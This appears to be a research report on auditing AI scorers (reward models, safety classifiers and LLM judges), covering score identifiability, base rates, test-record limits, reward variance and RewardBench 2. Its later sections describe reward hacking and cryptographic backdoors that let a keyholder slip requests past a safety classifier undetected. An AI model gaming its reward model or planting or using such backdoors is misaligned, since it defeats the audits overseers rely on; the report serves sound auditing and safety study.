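# Auditing AI systems that only output a score: reward models, safety classifiers and LLM judges

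## What these systems are and why a score reveals so little

Reward models, safety classifiers and LLM judges are AI systems that take in a text and return a number, a label or a short verdict about it. Companies that build chatbots run them mostly out of public view. A reward model supplies the scores a chatbot learns from during training, a safety classifier determines which requests the chatbot may answer, and a judge grades the answers. Most of these systems are themselves large language models (LLMs), programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict text, that have been adapted or instructed to rate it. In this report, *scorer* means any of the three.

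Auditing a scorer means looking for inputs that it scores wrongly and for what those errors have in common. Patterns in the errors matter because other systems use the scores. If a reward model overrates one kind of bad answer, a chatbot trained on its scores may give that kind of answer to all its users.

### A reward model rates two chat answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. One answer describes the two formats correctly. Another is just as fluent but invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test set for reward models, includes this pair among its examples. A reward model takes the question with one answer at a time and returns only a number, perhaps 3.1 for the first answer and 1.1 for the second.

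The usual way to build a reward model goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which described OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT's developers took a language model, removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions of the next word, and trained the model to output a single number instead. In the standard design, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small added layer called a linear head computes a weighted sum of the internal state at the last piece of the text. Whatever the model represents about the question and the answer, such as accuracy, tone, length or layout, can affect the score only through that sum.

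The training data consists of preference pairs, each containing two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. For InstructGPT, hired labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Newer collections are far larger. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a family of openly published reward models on 26 million pairs.

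A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, connects scores to preferences:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are the two responses, r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 between the scores means even odds. A gap of 1 means the model gives the first response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 means 88%, which is its estimate for the accurate cricket answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce −log σ(gap), where the gap is the better response's score minus the worse one's. This penalty is 0.13 when the better response scores 2 points higher and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

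Only differences between these scores matter. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. InstructGPT's developers, for example, shifted their scale so that answers written by labellers averaged zero. Because both responses in every training pair answer the same prompt, the formula doesn't even determine how the score of a cricket answer should compare with the score of a poem. The scores can also reflect labellers' mistakes, because the formula predicts which response a labeller would choose. If labellers miss the invented bonus, the wrong answer enters the data as the better one.

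Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot being trained, called the policy, writes a response, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the process repeats for thousands of rounds or more. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of a frozen starting copy, because the reward model only approximates what people want and a policy that drifts far can find its errors. The second method, best-of-N, leaves the policy unchanged. It samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In Lambert's example, four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and best-of-N keeps the first. Both methods favour high-scoring responses, even when the score is wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking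 when a policy earns high scores through the scorer's errors rather than through better responses.

### A safety classifier checks a biology question

A student asks Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models of 2026, how manufacturers produce a live vaccine. The answer involves growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, which someone with bad intentions might also want to learn. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems, called classifiers, screen the exchange. If one of them flags the exchange, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill. To build a classifier, the company writes rules about what is and isn't allowed, produces training examples from those rules, and trains a model on them.

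The classifier internally computes a number, and a threshold turns that number into an action. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. For several of them, they set the threshold so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. They also chained classifiers together. In one version, a model that used little compute checked everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a more accurate model that used more. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

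A classifier can flag harmless content (a false alarm) or let through content it should have flagged (a miss). Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, accepting many false alarms because it judged that a miss could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests.

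Because of the threshold, a classifier's overall accuracy can mislead. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared safety classifiers that wrote out their reasoning before answering with classifiers that answered directly. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a threshold that held false alarms to 1%, one classifier caught 40.0% of harmful texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. An auditor who knew only the accuracy figures would have recommended the worse configuration for a product that can tolerate few false alarms.

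Rarity distorts the picture further. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless ones. A million requests then contain 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier flags 95. They also contain 999,900 harmless ones, of which it flags about 5,000. So about 98% of the flags are false. The same classifier looks entirely different on other mixtures:

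| Share of requests that are harmful | Correct flags per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |
| 8% | 76,000 | 4,600 | 94% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |

Test sets often contain as many harmful texts as harmless ones, as in the top row, while real traffic is closer to the bottom row. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, therefore reports the share of flags that are correct (the *precision*) at assumed rates of harmful text of 1%, 5% and 10%, as well as on its balanced sets. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical behaviour by an AI system before it happens, assumes a rate of 8%.

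*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) derives the underlying rule for tools that predict violent crime. If 1% of cases are positive, half the flags are right only if the tool flags positive cases at least 99 times as often as negative ones. The classifier in the example has a ratio of 190, which is more than enough at 1%, but it would need 9,999 if only one case in 10,000 were positive. Even the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues reached would mean 500 flags per million requests. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, at least 400 of those flags would be false.

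Such a classifier can still be useful, since stopping 95 dangerous requests may justify 5,000 needless switches to a slightly weaker model. But the five dangerous requests it misses in this example are among roughly 995,000 unflagged ones, so an auditor will not find them by reading a random sample.

### A judge grades a maths answer

An LLM judge is a general language model that receives a question, a reference answer, a candidate answer and grading instructions in a single prompt. For example, one question in Malik and colleagues' test set asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and the reference answer is "acute scalene". One of the wrong answers in the set is that the triangle is obtuse because 80° is greater than 90°.

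*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which popularised the method, includes a prompt of this sort. It tells the model to compare the answer with the reference, identify and correct mistakes, and finish with a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can extract. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two other common formats: scoring a single answer without a reference and choosing the better of two answers. A reference helps most with factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

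Developers can adapt a judge to a new task by rewriting its prompt, without further training. Judges are also cheaper than human labelers. Lambert puts a human preference label at about a dollar or more and an AI label at less than a cent. When developers use a judge's verdicts as training rewards, they call the judge a generative reward model. Its errors then affect the model being trained, as a conventional reward model's would.

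*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM judges with trained reward models. A judge uses a rubric, a list of criteria that anyone can inspect and edit, but its developers have checked it against only a small number of human preferences. A reward model is trained on a great many human preferences but has no rubric to inspect.

### What an auditor cannot do, and what becomes easier

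An auditor can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, ask follow-up questions if the explanation looks thin, or put it in a simulated office with files and an email account and watch what it does. The chatbot's explanations may be false, but the auditor can still check them against its behaviour. A reward model can't explain its scores or take actions. If the auditor adds "Why?" to the end of the text, the model only returns a score for the longer text. LLM judges are a partial exception because many write out reasons before giving a verdict, though those reasons may not be what produced it.

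A score also doesn't show why the model gave it. The accurate cricket answer might get 3.1 because it is accurate, because it is neatly laid out, or because it sounds confident. The developers may not know either. Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI write that "we often don't deeply understand what the RM [reward model] is actually rewarding".

However, experiments on a scorer are much less noisy than experiments on a chatbot. A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can differ by chance, and an auditor has to average over many runs. A conventional reward model computes its score in one pass without generating text, so the same text gets the same score apart from tiny rounding differences. An auditor can therefore change one word and attribute the whole change in score to that edit. LLM judges do generate text, so some chance variation remains, and practitioners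 commonly set the randomness to zero to reduce it.

The other advantage is that auditors can test these systems at scale. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each rank 16 candidate answers per prompt, on prompts from seven benchmarks. An auditor with a copy of a small reward model can run millions of queries, which would be impractical with human interviewers and expensive with a chatbot that writes long replies. Some questions still can't be settled by any number of queries.

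### How much the auditor gets to see

Auditors get very different levels of access, and the most restricted see only the label. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a case like this. A Fable 5 user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a programmer who hasn't set up a fallback gets a code giving the reason for the stop. Neither learns how close the request was to the threshold. The checks also cover stored memories, files and web search results, so a user may not know which text triggered them. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those about biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, so well-meaning outside auditors have to pay too.

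A numeric score is much more informative than a label. The service that *SITO* audited returns a risk score along with its recommended action, so an auditor can work out how the classifier would perform at any threshold. A score also reveals effects too small to change the label, such as a rewording that raises a text's score from 0.2 to 0.4 when the threshold is 0.5.

An auditor who has a scorer's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it without limits or fees, examine its internal activity, and calculate which parts of a text raise or lower the score. Anyone can do this with the eight models that Liu and colleagues released.

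With access to the training data, an auditor may be able to find the cause of a bias. If a reward model favours long answers, the auditor can count how often the longer answer won in the preference pairs. The data behind Skywork-Reward-V2 is worth examining this way. People checked some of the roughly one million pairs from the first stage of its curation, but the rest of the 26 million came through an automatic stage without human labelling, so any bias in the models that sorted them could have passed into the data.

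A developer normally has all of this, but having a model's weights is not enough to understand it. Sodhi and colleagues, for example, chose to treat their reward models as black boxes and study them through their scores.

### What the score should have been

To tell that a score is wrong, an auditor needs a standard, an independent basis for what the score should have been, however much access they have to the system. The triangle example has one, because 80° is less than 90° whatever a labeller thinks.

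Most questions don't have such a clear right answer. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the reward models trained on their choices matched the preferences of labellers outside the training group about 70% of the time. That is 30 points short of perfect agreement, but nearly as good as could be expected given how often the labellers themselves disagreed.

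Safety standards are harder still, because they involve a choice of policy. In one example from Malik and colleagues, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the response marked as correct is a refusal. Many reasonable people would disagree, but a reward model loses a mark if it scores the helpful answer higher. What counts as a "false alarm" also depends on policy. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a virologist's legitimate question, the block is an error by the virologist's standard, but it follows Anthropic's rules, which deliberately cover research that could be used for good or harm.

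Some standards specify only how scores should relate to each other, so an auditor doesn't need to know the correct score for any answer. For example, "red" and "green" are both correct answers when a chatbot is asked to name a colour of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues test whether reward models score such answers nearly equally and place all of them above any wrong one. An auditor can also change something in an answer that should be irrelevant and require the score to stay the same. Somebody still has to decide what is irrelevant. Politeness should not affect the grade of a geometry proof, but it may be the main thing to grade in a reply to an angry customer.

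## What can be proved from scores alone

Mathematical proofs can answer some questions about a scorer before an auditor runs any tests. They show which scores an auditor can compare, how much an auditor can conclude from a run of clean tests, and why a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still be slow to improve a chatbot. They also show that querying the scorer cannot reveal one kind of sabotage. Each result rests on assumptions that real scorers may not meet.

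### Scores for different prompts are not comparable

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a labeller prefers one response depends only on the gap between the two scores. Now add a number c(x) to every score, and let that number be different for every prompt x:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so c(x) cancels when you subtract one score from the other. The new model r′ therefore predicts exactly the same preferences as r, so you can't distinguish the two models from preference pairs, however many you collect.

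The reverse holds too. Suppose two reward models predict the same preference probabilities for every pair. The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so equal probabilities mean equal gaps:

r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)

Rearranging gives r′(x, y1) − r(x, y1) = r′(x, y2) − r(x, y2). The two models therefore differ by the same amount on every response to a given prompt, so preferences determine a reward except for one constant per prompt.

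In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much various kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, which they call partial identifiability. In their setting, people can compare courses of action with different starting points, so only one constant, shared by all courses of action, remains undetermined. Chat data contains no comparisons between prompts, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant.

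The proof assumes unlimited data and labellers whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The second assumption matters because the size of a gap is inferred from how often labellers disagree. Skalse and colleagues show that if labellers never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only the order of the responses. The order may still be right if their mistakes follow some other pattern, but the gap sizes are then partly a product of the formula.

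The constants in a trained reward model come from its starting weights and the details of its training, and preferences do not correct them. They are harmless in the two main uses of a reward model, because best-of-N compares responses to one prompt, and in RLHF adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt favours none of them. They do matter when a developer applies one cutoff to all prompts, for instance by keeping every training example that scores above 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that blocking or routing requests by reward score needs an extra calibration layer, which converts scores into probabilities. A single conversion curve for all prompts could still be right on average but wrong for many individual prompts.

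An auditor has to design tests in which the free constant c(x) cancels. Suppose a medical answer scores 2.0 when the user says she is a nurse and 1.2 when she says she is a student. This difference may not show bias, because the edit changed the prompt and c(x) could account for all of it. The auditor can solve this by scoring a second answer, such as a refusal, under both prompts. If the refusal scores 0.5 for the nurse and 0.9 for the student, the full answer scores higher than the refusal by 1.5 for the nurse but only 0.3 for the student. These two gaps are comparable because the constant cancels within each.

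Pooling scores from different prompts can also mislead an auditor about LLM judges, even though they don't learn from Bradley-Terry pairs. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. About 74% of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts. Picking the response the judge rated highest for each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

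### Measuring how far apart two reward models are

The free constants also complicate a simple question: do two reward models want the same thing? Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores differences with no effect on which policy is best. It first removes additions to the reward that cancel out over a whole course of action. In a one-turn chat, the counterpart of this step is to subtract each prompt's average score. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of situations, and converts it to a distance:

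D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance between two models' scores is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect opposition. Suppose model A scores two answers to one prompt at 3 and 1, and two answers to another prompt at 0 and −2. Model B scores the same four answers at 10, 8, 20 and 18. The raw scores have a correlation of −0.71, as if the models disagreed. After each model's mean score for each prompt is subtracted, both sets become 1, −1, 1, −1, and the distance is 0.

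Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits *regret*, the true reward lost by training on the wrong reward function:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The weak point is K, which must be large enough that no situation is more than K times as common under the trained policies as in the auditor's sample. If training leads a chatbot to write some phrase a million times as often as it appeared in the sample, K is at least a million and the guarantee is worthless. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also showed that EPIC gives no guarantee under a stricter definition of regret. The paper's own family of distances does give one, but computing such a distance requires knowing how the environment responds to actions.

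Computing any such distance also requires a second reward function, and nobody has the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing models built by different methods and putting more trust in a large group that agrees. This is reasonable if the models' errors are independent, but models trained on the same labellers' choices can agree because they share the labellers' mistakes.

### How much a clean test record is worth

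Suppose a scorer fails on a share p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, that chance is about 5%. So an auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because with a higher rate, 3,000 tests would turn up no failures less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for other values of n gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three.

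On a service that handles ten million requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 10,000 failures a day. The clean record is compatible with any number from zero to 10,000. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need 30 million clean tests, each with a verified correct answer, which is equal to three days of traffic.

Public safety tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that finding no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set, would only limit the rate of harmful outputs to below about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no harmful outputs on the set 59% of the time.

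The rule holds only for the population from which the tests were drawn, so results on a set of textbook attacks don't limit the failure rate on what real attackers will send. The tests must also be independent, and a hundred rewordings of each of 30 questions don't count as 3,000 independent tests. Finally, the rule assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor's checks catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises readers of drug trials that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

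The choice of which requests to sample matters most when measuring a safety classifier's misses. In the earlier example, five dangerous requests were among roughly 995,000 unflagged ones, so an auditor who reads 3,000 of these at random has about a 1.5% chance of finding even one. Testing the classifier on 3,000 requests already known to be harmful is far more informative. If it catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of that kind.

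Even an accurate failure rate can understate the problem with a reward model, because developers use its scores to choose among responses. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 has a flaw, such as an invented citation, that the reward model scores above any response without it. A user who receives one random response sees the flaw 0.1% of the time. If the developer samples 64 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response has the flaw whenever any of the 64 does, which happens about 6% of the time (1 − 0.999⁶⁴).

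| Responses sampled per prompt | Batches containing the flaw | Clean tests needed to keep flawed winners below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 48,000 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 192,000 |
| 256 | 23% | 768,000 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 3.1 million |

The table assumes the worst case, in which the flawed response always gets the top score. It also assumes that the flaw is equally likely on every prompt. Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-N because it changes the policy so that flawed responses stop being rare.

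To estimate rare failures without millions of tests, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad output from a chatbot. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested. A similar approach might work for scorers that return a number, since their scores can reveal near misses. But such a forecast assumes that the trend continues, which isn't guaranteed.

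### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks correctly. How fast a policy learns from the scores is a separate matter. In a simplified form of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies the probability of a response by an amount that grows with its score. After one small step of size η, the average of any property f of the responses changes by approximately

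η × Cov(f, r)

where Cov is the covariance between the property and the score across the policy's responses to a prompt. If f is the score itself, the covariance is the *reward variance*, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's own responses spread. If f is true quality, progress depends both on how well the scores track quality and on how far apart they are.

A small example separates the two. A policy writes good, fair and poor answers equally often and almost never writes gibberish:

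| Answer | True quality | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly, while Model B gets one wrong because it scores poor answers above fair ones. But the covariance with true quality is 0.0033 for A and 0.083 for B, so quality initially rises 25 times as fast under B. Nearly all of Model A's score range separates gibberish from everything else, a distinction this policy doesn't need to learn.

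*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves versions of this for policy gradient, the method developers actually use. Its first theorem is that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. The theorem covers any language model that generates one token at a time, but it assumes exact calculations and infinitely small training steps.

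A second theorem is that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that is nearly always wrong can be fast. The proof constructs the inaccurate model by giving a high score to one excellent response and ranking almost everything else incorrectly. A third theorem is that the best reward model depends on the policy. A model that rewards only one excellent answer is useless to a policy that almost never writes that answer, but another policy may learn from it quickly. Both proofs treat the policy as a table with a separate adjustable entry for every possible response, unlike any real language model.

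To test the effect in practice, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the true standard. They squeezed its scores together without changing their order, which gave them a perfectly accurate model with low variance. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter chatbot separately with this model and with each of five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the chatbot's own response pairs correctly. The perfectly accurate model raised true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. They put all the models' scores on a common scale, because otherwise multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold and make the comparison meaningless.

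Accuracy still matters because, in longer training, an inaccurate reward model's errors can stop true quality from rising or make it fall. In best-of-N, a perfectly accurate model is always optimal, since only the order of the scores matters. But the theorems show that a reward model can't be certified for training from its accuracy alone, or without examining the policy it will train.

Which errors an auditor should worry about also depends on the policy being trained. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy with one prompt. An undeserved low score usually does little harm if it falls below the policy's current average, unless it is given to the best answer. Some errors even help. If a policy often writes mediocre answers and seldom excellent ones, correct scores can keep it writing mediocre ones for a long time, and scoring those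 too low helps it move past them. An overrated response that the policy almost never writes is also nearly harmless, but the proof requires the response to be exponentially rarer the longer training runs, so it does not cover a flaw that turns up once in 1,000 responses.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the covariance formula to predict how editing a reward model would change a policy's behavior (*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*). They sampled responses from the policy, scored them with the old and new reward models, and calculated how the change in score varied with features such as headings, lists and length. They compared responses only within a prompt, so the free constants cancelled. They fixed their predictions before starting 54 training runs. For six of the eight edits, they correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the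 forecast was consistent across starting policies, and explained 82% of the size of the changes. They excluded the other two edits under a rule set in advance because the responses had grown out of control.

Forecasting quality was harder. Wang and colleagues ranked the edits by how far they expected each one to push the reward model's scores above those of two stronger models. The ranking was nearly right over the first 30 training steps, with a correlation of 0.94, but by step 200 the order had reversed. The formula applies only to a small step from the current policy, and by then the policy had moved too far.

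### Backdoors that querying cannot find

More tests always tighten the limit on an accidental failure rate, but they may achieve nothing against a deliberate saboteur. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company has built in a *backdoor*, a hidden way to change its decisions. The company then sells applicants a service that gets their loans approved by changing a few digits of the amount requested.

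The construction uses digital signatures, which computers use to verify who sent a message. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's decision. Otherwise, the decision stands. An auditor without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and modified classifiers differ. If one string in 2¹²⁸ were a valid signature, a billion random guesses would have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of finding it.

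Roughly, the theorem is that for every training procedure, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by querying the classifier. An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A dishonest supplier could plant such a backdoor in a safety classifier and let anyone with the key get any request past it. Seeing some of those requests would not help the auditor construct a new one.

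Access to the weights helps only partly. In the signature version the checker isn't disguised, so an auditor might notice it but still couldn't trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read every weight, under stronger cryptographic assumptions. Their proofs cover two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, not the large language models behind today's scorers.

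The difficulty of finding these backdoors comes entirely from the secret key. Accidental flaws have no key, so the theorem doesn't establish how hard they are to find. If a reward model overrates long answers, anyone who tries long answers can discover the flaw, but a rare flaw can go undetected through a great many random tests. An auditor's failure to find a backdoor is no evidence that a capable saboteur didn't plant one.

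*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can act only through the labels on training examples, including poisoned preference pairs. For such a backdoor to work, ordinary training must be able to learn its secret rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples of the rule can then learn it by running the same training. But the defender's examples must include inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has none.

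When the supplier controls the weights or the random numbers used in training, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure with properly generated random numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The proof also works only when the customer has specified the procedure, which a company that buys a finished safety classifier usually hasn't done.

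## Agreement with labelled answers

The most common audit of a scorer is a benchmark, a fixed set of examples for which someone has already decided the right answers. The auditor runs the scorer on every example and counts how often it agrees with those answers. A benchmark is inexpensive to run, anyone can repeat it, and it gives a single number that developers can quote when they release a reward model and use when they choose one. That number is useful only if the labels are right and it predicts how well the scorer will perform in actual use.

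### How RewardBench 2 works

The first RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) tested reward models on pairs of responses and counted how often they scored the better one higher. For the second version, Malik et al. collected 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right response and three wrong ones. A reward model gets a point only if it scores the right response above all three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts come from unpublished chatbot conversations, which makes them less likely to be in a model's training data.

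| Domain | Prompts | What the right response does | Source of the labels | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two LLMs that had to agree, with human spot checks | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | A program | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | Majority vote among answers, then a human check of every item | 77.6 |
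| Safety | 450 | Declines a request it should decline | An LLM with a rubric, then a human check of every item | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question the user asked | Wrong answers come from a deliberately altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | The benchmark's developers, with AI help | 81.2 |

The top model in the paper's ranking was an 8-billion-parameter member of the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, with an average of 84.1. A high score means different things in different domains. Each safety prompt comes with one refusal and three responses that comply, so a model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect score in that domain. In the Ties domain, part of the score depends on whether the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

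The overall score weights the six domains equally, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. The small domains also make the overall score imprecise. Sampling error alone is about 7 points either way on the 160 instruction prompts and about 2 points either way on the overall score, which is about the same as the top model's 2.0-point lead over the runner-up.

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor, partly because they must pick the correct response out of four instead of two. A model that picks the better response in 90% of pairs will rank the correct response above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time if the comparisons are independent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 79.5 on the four-way version. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split the same prompts into pairs, leaving out the Ties subset,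 and Gemini then chose correctly 90.1% of the time. The best judges in that pairwise test, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored about 93%, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

Malik and colleagues also found a sign that developers had overfitted to the first benchmark. They trained many reward models, varying the starting model, the data and the training settings. Scores on the two benchmarks rose and fell together for these models, but the correlation was weaker for models that other developers had released, as one would expect if those developers had been selecting models by their scores on the first version. This doesn't prove overfitting, because the correlation would also be weaker if the released models' scores bunched near the top of the first benchmark, even if nobody had overfitted.

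### What a benchmark score predicts

Malik and colleagues tested their benchmark against both main uses of a reward model. The first was best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of 16 responses. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. Factuality scores were the most predictive, and maths scores were especially predictive of results in maths and coding. But the models ranged from poor to excellent, so the correlation doesn't show that the benchmark can rank the best five correctly.

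For the second test, they used 17 of the reward models to train a chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version that had learned directly from preference pairs, without a reward model, scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the chatbot to roughly that level, so a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made little difference to the chatbot's performance. Low benchmark scores were still a rough sign of the worst reward models.

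Some high-scoring reward models did much worse when their lineage differed from the policy's, meaning that developers had built the two from different starting models. This happened even with reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but went through different later training. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Reward models also did worse when their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Other benchmarks failed to predict these drops too, which fits the theorem of Razin and colleagues that the best reward model depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-ranked model and apply it to their own starting model, instead of downloading that model.

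This experiment may hide differences between reward models because Malik and colleagues reported results for the best saved copy of the chatbot from several runs, not the last one. A reward model can look good by that measure if the chatbot improved at first, even if it later learned to exploit the reward model's errors and got worse.

A benchmark can predict training results when its content is close to what the policy will do. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, CARB, from 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, covering everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. To compare it with M-RewardBench, a translation of the first RewardBench into other languages, they trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models and tested the chatbots on cultural tasks. CARB scores accounted for more than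 60% of the variation in the results, while M-RewardBench scores accounted for less than 10%, which was not distinguishable from chance.

Translated general questions seem to be a poor test of cultural knowledge. M-RewardBench might still predict general ability in other languages, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. Their 17 reward models also came from various starting models, yet CARB's predictions held up. This seems to conflict with the lineage effect, but Zhang and colleagues used a different training algorithm and different tests, so we can't tell from the two studies how general the effect is.

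### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

When a judge writes out its reasoning, an auditor can check the reasoning as well as the verdict. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response offers comfort and some advice in a bulleted list, and the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The judge correctly prefers the first response but cites the bullet points as its reason. A benchmark counts this as a success, but a policy trained on the judge's verdicts may learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

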